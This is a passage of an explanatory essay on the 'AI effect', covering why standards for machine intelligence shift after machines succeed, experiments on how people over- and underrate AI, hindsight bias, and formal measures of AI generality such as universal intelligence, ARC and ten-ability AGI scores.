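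General models can also play long games without special training for them. In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, an adventure that takes people many hours. It played through a harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools. An independent developer had built the harness, which gave Gemini information about the map and helped it navigate, so some of the credit belongs to the developer, much as some of the credit for Eurisko's fleets belonged to Lenat. The model had not needed a new training run, and the same weights could also write code or summarize a report.

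## Why standards change after a machine succeeds

Many of the reversals so far happened because people learned something about a program or a task. In the AI effect, people think less of an ability simply because a machine now has it. The two are hard to tell apart because a critic who has learned something may use the same words as one who is merely defensive.

### Who said it first

Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a "chorus of critics" objected that this wasn't thinking. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes this passage and adds that the denial always comes after the machine has succeeded. There are exceptions, however, such as Searle's 1980 argument, which covered machines far more capable than any that existed.

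The best-known short version of this idea is Tesler's Theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", and Hofstadter printed nearly the same words in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In his *CV*, Tesler writes that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which he dates from memory to around 1970. The earliest example of this wording in Garson's *Quote*, a chronology of such sayings posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, is from 2017, when Garry Kasparov attributed it to Tesler.

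John McCarthy is credited with saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The earliest source for this attribution in Garson's chronology is the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, who made it in October 2011, the month McCarthy died. McCarthy may well have said it, but the idea was much older by then. An anonymous version, "If it's useful, it isn't AI", dates from September 1984. In April 1985 Roger Schank and Larry Hunter wrote that when an AI idea becomes a useful system, "in some sense it isn't AI anymore". A similar line attributed to Edward Feigenbaum dates from 1988.

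The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in *Wired* in 2002 that once people understand how a piece of intelligence works, they dismiss it as mere computation, whether or not it is useful.

### One name for three changes

Tesler's correction matters because the two wordings describe different things, and his is about intelligence. If people stop thinking that playing checkers takes intelligence, they have changed their minds about an ability. Shannon's dilemma, in which people must either admit that mechanized thinking is possible or restrict their concept of thinking, is also about this kind of change.

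The misquotation is about the name of a field. Recognizing speech and reading printed text were once central problems in AI research, but they came to be seen as ordinary engineering when programs could do both reliably. A speech program can stop being called AI without anyone deciding that understanding speech takes no intelligence.

A test can also stop counting as evidence of a machine's broader ability. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but few people concluded that it could replace a lawyer. Although people still regard the exam as a hard test for human candidates, they doubt that a pass means the same thing for a language model.

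These changes need different explanations. Psychology may explain why people revise their view of an ability, but the name of a field depends heavily on who funds it. Whether to keep a test is partly a question of fact, because a test can turn out to measure something other than what people thought.

### Overrating at first

People often overestimate new AI systems, especially the breadth of their abilities. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or a language model. The researchers chose models that did about as well as the human partners on each topic.

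A third of the participants never saw their partner's scores. They expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12, and an AI to beat them by 3.0. The rest saw the scores after every set, but at the end they still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 points above equally good human partners.

Participants also expected an AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, but the scores were about as closely related for the AI as for people. Kelly and colleagues call this expectation a "general intelligence" bias. It resembles the old mistake about chess, though trivia about cities and trivia about art are much more alike than chess and poetry.

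Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied what people infer from the difficulty of a task in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems to human volunteers and to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The volunteers got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems, whether people found them easy or hard.

Next, 911 participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on these problems, and another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants rated a person's chance of solving it 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's 3.2 points lower. The correct adjustment for ChatGPT was close to zero.

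Participants then saw how the person or ChatGPT had done on a different problem. They raised their expectations more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. This is sensible when judging people, since someone who can do hard sums can usually do easy ones. ChatGPT did not follow that pattern, so its successes misled participants.

A further experiment tested whether experience would correct them. In it, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

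When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an anonymous "black box". The groups were small, fewer than 60 people each, but the difference is large and in the direction the theory predicted.

This experiment is about as close as a laboratory is likely to get to the public reaction to a chess program. Chess is hard for people, so a machine that wins at it seems bound to be able to do everything people find easier. The result also suggests why "thinking machine" and "electronic brain" were unhelpful names, since human-sounding names encourage people to expect a human pattern of strengths.

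However, there are limits to how far people generalize. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise it. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, doesn't change how well people expect the model to do arithmetic.

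This seems to conflict with the bias that Kelly and colleagues found, but the experiments tested different things. One answer is much less evidence than a score on 12 questions, and only Kelly and colleagues compared expectations of machines with expectations of people. Together, the results suggest that people who see success in one subject expect it in subjects they consider related, and that they may consider too many subjects related when judging a machine.

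A model that answers one question correctly can still fail a similar one. Llama-2 worked out a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but lost track in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right.

Vafa and colleagues also compared how well eight models matched people's expectations. When trusting a wrong answer counted as no worse than distrusting a right one, GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. They then supposed that people would use a model only when at least 99% sure of it, which gives wrong answers 99 times the weight of right ones. Under that assumption, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

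The researchers suggest this happens because a capable model gives people false confidence about the questions it can't answer. That is plausible, but the gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny. They also used a small language model to estimate what people would believe about each pair of questions, so the ranking doesn't directly measure human trust.

### Underrating later

The same habit that leads people to overrate a machine after it succeeds at a hard task leads them to underrate it after it fails at an easy one. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's expectations more than a failure on a hard one, although for ChatGPT the two kinds of failure were equally informative. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar finding by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants thought a model less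 accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible".

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea again outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. The answers were all equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is a more understandable mistake than a recommendation for baby food.

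The stranger mistakes lowered parents' opinion of the performance of Dewey, the chatbot, 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, parents chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

People may also give more weight to failures than to successes in general. Vafa and colleagues' model, based on the judgments they collected, predicted that people would revise their opinion 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting program after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

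Together these findings could explain why a machine's reputation rises and then falls while the machine stays the same. A public demonstration usually shows the machine succeeding at something hard. Everyday use then reveals failures at things a child could do. Some of the fall is a fair correction, as when McDermott pointed out that Deep Blue could not recognize a chess piece. But people who overrated the machine because of one impressive result can also overcorrect when they see it make one silly mistake.

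Tesler instead thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they decide that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces this way of defining people through Aristotle and Christianity to European schools, whose logic lessons taught for some sixteen centuries that humans are the rational animal.

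The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested something close to Tesler's explanation in *The AI Effect* (2023). They listed 20 human traits, ten of which people think machines share to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a personality, being moral and having relationships, seemed distinctively human. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human.

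Participants who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human traits. Further experiments had the same result and brought the total to nearly 5,000 participants. People did not downgrade the traits that machines share, though the researchers had expected them to. Santoro said in Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023) that people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature".

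The experiments named after the AI effect did not find what McCorduck and Tesler described. Participants came to see love and humour as more important to being human, but they did not see logic as less important. They were also not asked what requires intelligence. The results support the idea that people want to feel special, but are evidence against the idea that people protect this feeling by devaluing whatever machines can do, at least after reading one article.

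Participants read those articles before ChatGPT came out, so people who now use language models daily might respond differently. PsyPost describes more recent research that suggests a different reaction, called "assimilation-induced dehumanization", in which people group humans with machines that seem to have emotions and come to see humans as less human.

Experiments on art give clearer evidence of prejudice because researchers can change the label and keep the work the same. In the four experiments in *Defending humankind* (2023), with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

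*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports a similar penalty for creative writing. The researchers tried several ways to reduce it, including describing the AI in more human terms and telling readers that a person had been involved. Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the bias was very hard to remove.

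Krašovec thinks the more basic cause is that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they can't easily imagine one without the other. Because they are sure a machine isn't self-aware, they conclude that it can't be intelligent. On this view, the same habit of measuring every intelligence against our own also produces the ELIZA effect, which was common when programs were weak. The AI effect became common as programs grew stronger.

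The proposed link between intelligence and self-awareness is plausible, but the historical account is too simple. The critics McCorduck described were responding to early programs such as Samuel's, while Kelly and colleagues found in 2023 that people overrated language models. Underrating and overrating machines can coexist, probably even in the same person.

### Remembering what seemed obvious

Hindsight bias makes these changes of opinion hard to notice. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, each with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome had been. Four other groups read the same description with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one.

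One description covered a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know the result. In all 24 such comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, people who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher chance than people who didn't know the result, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

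Being told an outcome about doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it. Suppose someone in 1979 would have given plain search a 10% chance of beating the world chess champion, or odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, so after 1997 the same person might think the chance had always been about 18%. This is only an illustration, since the students judged a war, a riot and two patients in therapy.

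The outcome the students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read that the British won thought it important that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas won thought it much less important. Histories of AI can be distorted in the same way. Once a program has turned out to be narrow, its builder's modest remarks seem most important and the excitement about it seems foolish. If the program had led to general intelligence, historians would probably quote the excitement instead.

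In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They overestimated what they would have known. People who say they never thought chess required intelligence may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat that second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 replication by Seda and colleagues with 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and its pooled effect was only 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, had a very similar design that also looked at symptoms of depression, so the two failures may not be independent.

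Psychologists have found hindsight bias in hundreds of other studies, so the failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect in Fischhoff's set-up than on whether the bias exists. Some of the bias may be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) found that it appeared alongside better estimates of things people had not yet judged. After Deep Blue, people did know more about what chess requires, but they were wrong to think they had known it all along.

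### What the label is worth

The number of things called "AI" has grown in recent years, and none of this psychology explains why programs have sometimes gained the label. If people only took it away from whatever worked, the number would keep shrinking.

The value of the label "AI" better explains why standards change. After the expert-system boom collapsed, some researchers avoided the term because it reminded people of broken promises, and IBM denied that Deep Blue was AI at all. Later the term became an advantage. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* describes how "AI" displaced "machine learning" as the name for much the same work. Researchers did not choose this change, which came from funding programmes and the way institutions described the work to the public.

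Funding also affects what people say about research problems. A researcher asking for money has a reason to describe a new system as a step towards something much larger, as Rosenblatt and the Navy did with the perceptron. Once the public thinks a problem is solved, funding for it can run out, as Schaeffer found when he asked for a grant to work on checkers. Researchers then have a reason to present the next unsolved problem as the real test of intelligence, whether or not it is.

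Much more now depends on whether a system is judged to be generally intelligent. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an agreement under which Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI. When the companies revised the agreement in October 2025, they extended some of Microsoft's rights to 2032, even for models made after AGI. They also required an independent expert panel to verify any such announcement.

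An expert panel is a sensible precaution when both companies have a financial stake in what counts as AGI. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", and the experts would still have to decide what counts as most work and how much better than humans is enough.

### When a test deserves to be dropped

People who defend a machine's intelligence often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, or changing the standard after the machine has met it. The accusation is fair only if the new standard has no better support than the old one.

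Dropping a test is justified if there is evidence, beyond a machine having passed, that something can pass it without having what it was meant to measure. One way to check a critic's objection is to hide whether a person or a machine took the test. It is a real objection to the test if it still makes sense, and an objection only to the machine if it doesn't.

People were right to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, because Deep Blue's win helped to show that a system can play chess at champion level without broad abilities. The same reasoning applies when nobody knows whether the candidate is a machine. If it chose brilliant moves but couldn't say what checkmate is, recognize a knight or learn any other game, nobody would call it general, whatever it was made of. The claim that playing chess takes no intelligence is separate and would need its own evidence.

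Participants in *Defending humankind* found a machine-made picture more creative when they didn't know a machine had made it. Labeling the picture as machine-made gave them no information about how the machine worked or what else it could do. It is reasonable to value art, and judge its creativity, by how it came about, just as a perfect forgery is worth less than the original. But if people decide in advance that only humans can be creative, asking them to judge pictures can't test whether machines are.

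A critic can also reach a defensible conclusion for a bad reason. Krašovec discusses writers who later dismissed AlphaGo's success because the program was not sentient, meaning that it felt nothing. Go was never a test of sentience, and everyone involved knew before the match that the program was not supposed to be sentient, so the result gave these critics no new reason to raise the subject. They could have objected instead that AlphaGo played only Go, which was true and would apply to any system with the same limits.

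Asking for breadth was nothing new when Deep Blue won, since Simon, Newell and McCarthy had all raised the question by 1959. This history doesn't fit well with Scientific American's account, which presents the idea of AGI as a product of moving goalposts. In that account, the term emerged as machines met one standard after another, and systems like Deep Blue then had to succeed at everything else as well. But Gubrud was writing about arms races when he used the term.

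The same article has a better argument, which its author heard from a friend. If you took today's AI back to 1995, most people would say it had humanlike intelligence, or more. They probably would, which is good evidence that standards have changed since then but weaker evidence that the standards of 1995 were right. People seeing a language model for the first time would assume it had all the other abilities of a person who talks that well, as the participants in these experiments mistakenly did. Their opinion wouldn't be worth much more than ours until they had used it for a while on tasks they had chosen themselves.

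## Measuring generality after the fact

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) argues that early AI researchers had no shared definition of intelligence, so each research programme judged its own progress, and what counted as intelligence changed as machines succeeded. Since 2007, several groups have tried to set a fixed standard with a formula, a table or a group of tests.

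People can apply these measures to old systems, but the measures all came after Deep Blue, and their inventors already thought that Deep Blue was narrow. A low ranking for Deep Blue is therefore a sign that the measure works, and tells us almost nothing new about the machine.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, condenses many psychologists' definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

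The full definition adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

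There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so one that takes 10 more bits counts 1/1,024 as much. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, if a question on an intelligence test is what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

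Deep Blue does very well in chess but badly in almost every other environment, and chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. The learner can't learn to alternate between two actions, because its table doesn't include what it did last. But it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments, so it ranks above Deep Blue.

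Nobody can calculate the exact score of any agent, because nobody can calculate K in general. To show that a program is the shortest one that produces a given description, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and might still produce the description, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

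The weights are also less objective than they look, because the length of a program depends on the machine, or programming language, it is written for. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable machine. But each extra bit halves the weight, so even 10 of them reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. Someone could raise Deep Blue's score by choosing a language with chess as a built-in command.

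*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, anyone weighting the environments would need another reason to choose one set of weights over another.

### Skill and how a system got it

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is not enough to measure intelligence, because a machine's builders can "buy" skill with hand-written knowledge or unlimited training data. He gives the example of a program that finds the recorded situation most similar to the current one and repeats the action stored with it. With enough records, the program could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for anything else.

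Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, he takes the average of this quantity over a chosen range of tasks:

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is the information it got from practice. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system or its developers had prepared for. The full version also gives each task a value and, like universal intelligence, can only be approximated.

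As an invented example, suppose two programs start with 10 units of priors and reach a skill of 80 at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first needed 10 units of experience, so it scores (80 × 0.5) ÷ (10 + 10) = 2. The second needed 990 units, so it scores (80 × 0.5) ÷ (10 + 990) = 0.04. They play equally well, but the first is 50 times as intelligent by this measure.

Deep Blue scores very low because its skill came almost entirely from priors. Samuel's checkers program was much weaker at checkers than Deep Blue was at chess, but it might well score higher because it learned some of its skill from a few hours of play. It would still lose credit for the 38 measures that Samuel wrote.

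Chollet was equally unimpressed by OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2. It had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. He also pointed out that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been used outside board games. That was fair in 2019, but DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices.

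Chollet uses his definition to explain the AI effect. He argues that critics were right to say a chess program wasn't thinking, because the intelligence belonged to the engineers who wrote it. Such a program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" used to write down a proof. This explanation fits Deep Blue well but is weaker for a trained network, whose engineers may not know how it solves a problem. For trained networks, Chollet relies on his other argument, that more training data can raise skill without broadening it.

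### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a set of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for this kind of intelligence. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the solver has to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle, and in another, find the shape that appears most often. The solver gets three tries to produce an answer that is right in every square.

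The puzzles' design follows from the formula. To keep priors equal, the puzzles use no words or learned symbols, only ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. To limit experience, each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. Chollet also kept 200 puzzles secret, so that developers couldn't solve them and program in the answers. He thought that kind of programming had spoiled earlier attempts to give machines IQ tests, starting with Evans's ANALOGY, a 1960s program for geometric analogies.

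Chollet acknowledged that his evidence that people could solve every ARC puzzle came from three people with high IQs, at least one of whom had solved each puzzle. He also said he had not tested whether success at ARC predicts success at anything else. He admitted that his hopes for ARC could prove as wrong as Newell's hope, in 1973, that chess programs would lead to broader abilities.

In 2019, François Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on ARC. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that models have since come close to the maximum score on the original puzzles, and that two harder versions have followed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the third version, depending on the harness, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

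There are reasons to doubt that a high ARC score means what Chollet hoped, so replacing the test as soon as machines pass it is not necessarily moving the goalposts. The score counts solved puzzles but doesn't measure the efficiency in his definition of intelligence. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. *PotARCin* examines whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use the rule in closely related tasks, as a person who had understood it could. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure skill at one class of puzzle.

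Chollet also suggested turning ordinary games into tests of intelligence. A developer would train a program on one game, and an independent tester would then measure how much practice the program needed to master several variants the developer had never seen. The networks that failed when researchers altered *Breakout* would have done badly on such a test.

### Separating breadth from level

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) starts with two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 on six tests. One does fairly well on all six. The other does extremely well on four and fails two completely, so it looks less general. But grouping the tests' 24 questions by subject shows that the first agent failed every question in one of the four subjects.

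To avoid depending on such groups, they sort problems by difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They call an agent fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond. "Spread" measures how far an agent is from this pattern:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality is 1 ÷ S, where S is the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. An agent that solves every problem up to 5 has a capability of 5 and a spread of √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the problems at every difficulty, from the easiest to the hardest, also has a capability of 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2.

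The researchers tried this on 48 people and 12 programs that had to complete series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series that followed the kind of pattern they relied on, but not easy ones that followed another kind. But in a different test, based on learning from rewards, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and, by the same measure, more general.

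The results depend on how researchers define difficulty. In a comparison of 419 programs for telling three species of iris apart, the most general program was a type of decision tree under one definition and a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, under another.

Someone must also choose the problems. Deep Blue could be rated very general if they were all chess positions, since it handles easy and hard positions well, but it would fail most of the easy problems if the set included stories, drawings and conversations.

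### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems with a table instead of a formula. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and the rows compare their performance with that of people. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, respectively, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

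*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints most of the table. SHRDLU is listed as Emerging Narrow, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow. ChatGPT and Google's Bard, early chatbots built on language models, are listed as Emerging AGI. Unlike most public arguments about AGI, the table separates level from breadth, so a chatbot can be in a lower row than Deep Blue and still count as general.

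Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue and AlphaGo in the same category, even though people wrote Deep Blue's evaluation function by hand and AlphaGo learned much of its skill. As *Defining AI Agents* explains, they judge what a system can do, not how it does it. This is nearly the opposite of Chollet's approach, although Morris and colleagues do expect a general system to be able to learn new skills.

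If systems were classed only as narrow or general, the General Problem Solver, which handled 11 kinds of task, would count as narrow along with Deep Blue, which handled one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes five levels of generality. The fourth is for an agent that can work in most areas of human thought, so systems with a modest range can be placed at lower levels.

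Calling the lowest level of general AI "Emerging AGI" also means that some form of AGI had arrived by 2023. The word "emerging" weakens that claim, but a headline could easily leave it out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

Google DeepMind published a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), because discussions of AGI still lacked a firm basis in measurement. The paper proposes a list of human mental abilities that an AGI should match and a framework for testing them. According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), the list has ten abilities, including perception, memory and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking).

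### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had also settled on ten abilities. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total:

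| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each ability counts for at most 10% of an AI's score, so superhuman skill at mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory. Deep Blue would score about zero, because chess isn't one of the abilities measured.

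The definition describes the tasks but doesn't specify the questions. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two testers could choose different questions and get different scores. The definition also assumes that a list of abilities drawn from human test results suits machines. Chollet had advised against using such lists as a strict template, partly because psychologists still disagree about them.

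Hendrycks and colleagues also chose how many abilities to count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that a standard list has 16, from which they dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. If those six counted as much as the other ten and both models scored zero on them, GPT-4's total would fall to about 17% and GPT-5's to about 36%. Leaving them out is reasonable for a test of mental ability, but not for a test of whether a machine could do a physical job such as plumbing.

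Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores, because an AI could then look fairly general while lacking an essential ability. He prefers averages that low scores pull down more sharply. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati calculates a range of averages, from the ordinary one to the much stricter harmonic mean, and combines them into one score. On this score, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

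He is right that an ordinary average can hide a serious gap. But his own scores depend partly on replacing each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down. GPT-5's geometric mean, 16% by his method, would be zero without this substitution.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a stricter rule. A system can reach a given level only if its worst result in each family of tasks meets a minimum.

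### Two machines with the same average

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A tester scores systems on five families of tasks: games, language, mathematics, vision and planning. A chess engine scores 100 on games and 0 on everything else. A weak all-rounder solves the easiest fifth of the problems in every family and scores 20 on each, so both systems average 20.

Now the tester decides games are too important to count as one family and splits them into ten, making 14 families in all. If the ten are kinds of chess, such as endgames and fast games, the engine scores 100 on all of them. If they are ten different games, it scores 100 on chess and 0 on the other nine. The all-rounder scores 20 on every family in both cases.

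| Measure | All-rounder, all versions | Engine, five families | Engine, ten kinds of chess | Engine, ten different games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 20 | 20 | 71 | 7 |
| Geometric mean | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of families with at least 10 | 100% | 20% | 71% | 7% |
| Share of families with at least 50 | 0% | 20% | 71% | 7% |
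| Spread (lower is more general) | 0 | 40 | 45 | 26 |

On the ordinary average, the engine goes from a tie to being far ahead or far behind, although neither machine has changed. The all-rounder looks much broader with a pass mark of 10 and useless with a pass mark of 50.

The spread is calculated on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, assuming that the engine solves game problems at every difficulty. It falls to 26 in the last column, even though the engine can't play nine of the ten games, because the engine solves so few problems overall. A normalized version from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues corrects for this, giving the engine 0 in all three cases and the all-rounder 1, the highest possible score.

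Weighting simple tasks more heavily, as universal intelligence does, would also change the result. If games took three more bits to describe than each of the other four original families, they would count one eighth as much, and the engine's average would drop from 20 to 3. These scores aren't enough to rank the machines by Chollet's measure, which also depends on how much each machine knew at the start and how much it practised.

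### How far the measures agree

Each of these measures requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. Legg and Hutter criticized ordinary intelligence tests because the problems and weights reflect the culture and values of the people who write them. They tried to avoid this by including every environment a computer could simulate, but they still had to choose a machine for measuring simplicity. Chollet accepted the problem, writing that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective".

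Many reasonable ways of measuring generality can lead to the same verdict, so some verdicts are better supported than others. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead unless it counts a higher score against a model. Fourati's stricter averages never put GPT-4 ahead either.

The measures agree much less about how far GPT-5 was from AGI. It scored 57% with ten equally weighted abilities, about 36% with 16, and 24% by Fourati's method. Its lowest score on any single ability was zero. Comparisons between systems are therefore more trustworthy than claims that a system is a certain percentage of the way to AGI.

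Neither the chess engine nor the all-rounder is at least as good as the other at everything, so ranking them means weighing skill against breadth. But anyone who asks which is more general already accepts that breadth matters, so the systems can't be ranked by their highest scores. A tester who split games into ten kinds of chess would also have to explain why language was still a single family of tasks. Deep Blue is narrow on any measure that covers a fair variety of tasks.

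Systems such as Gato are harder to judge. Gato looks broad by the number of tasks it can perform, but it does badly by Chollet's standard because it needed a huge number of recorded examples to learn them.

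## Language models and the claims of 2023 to 2026

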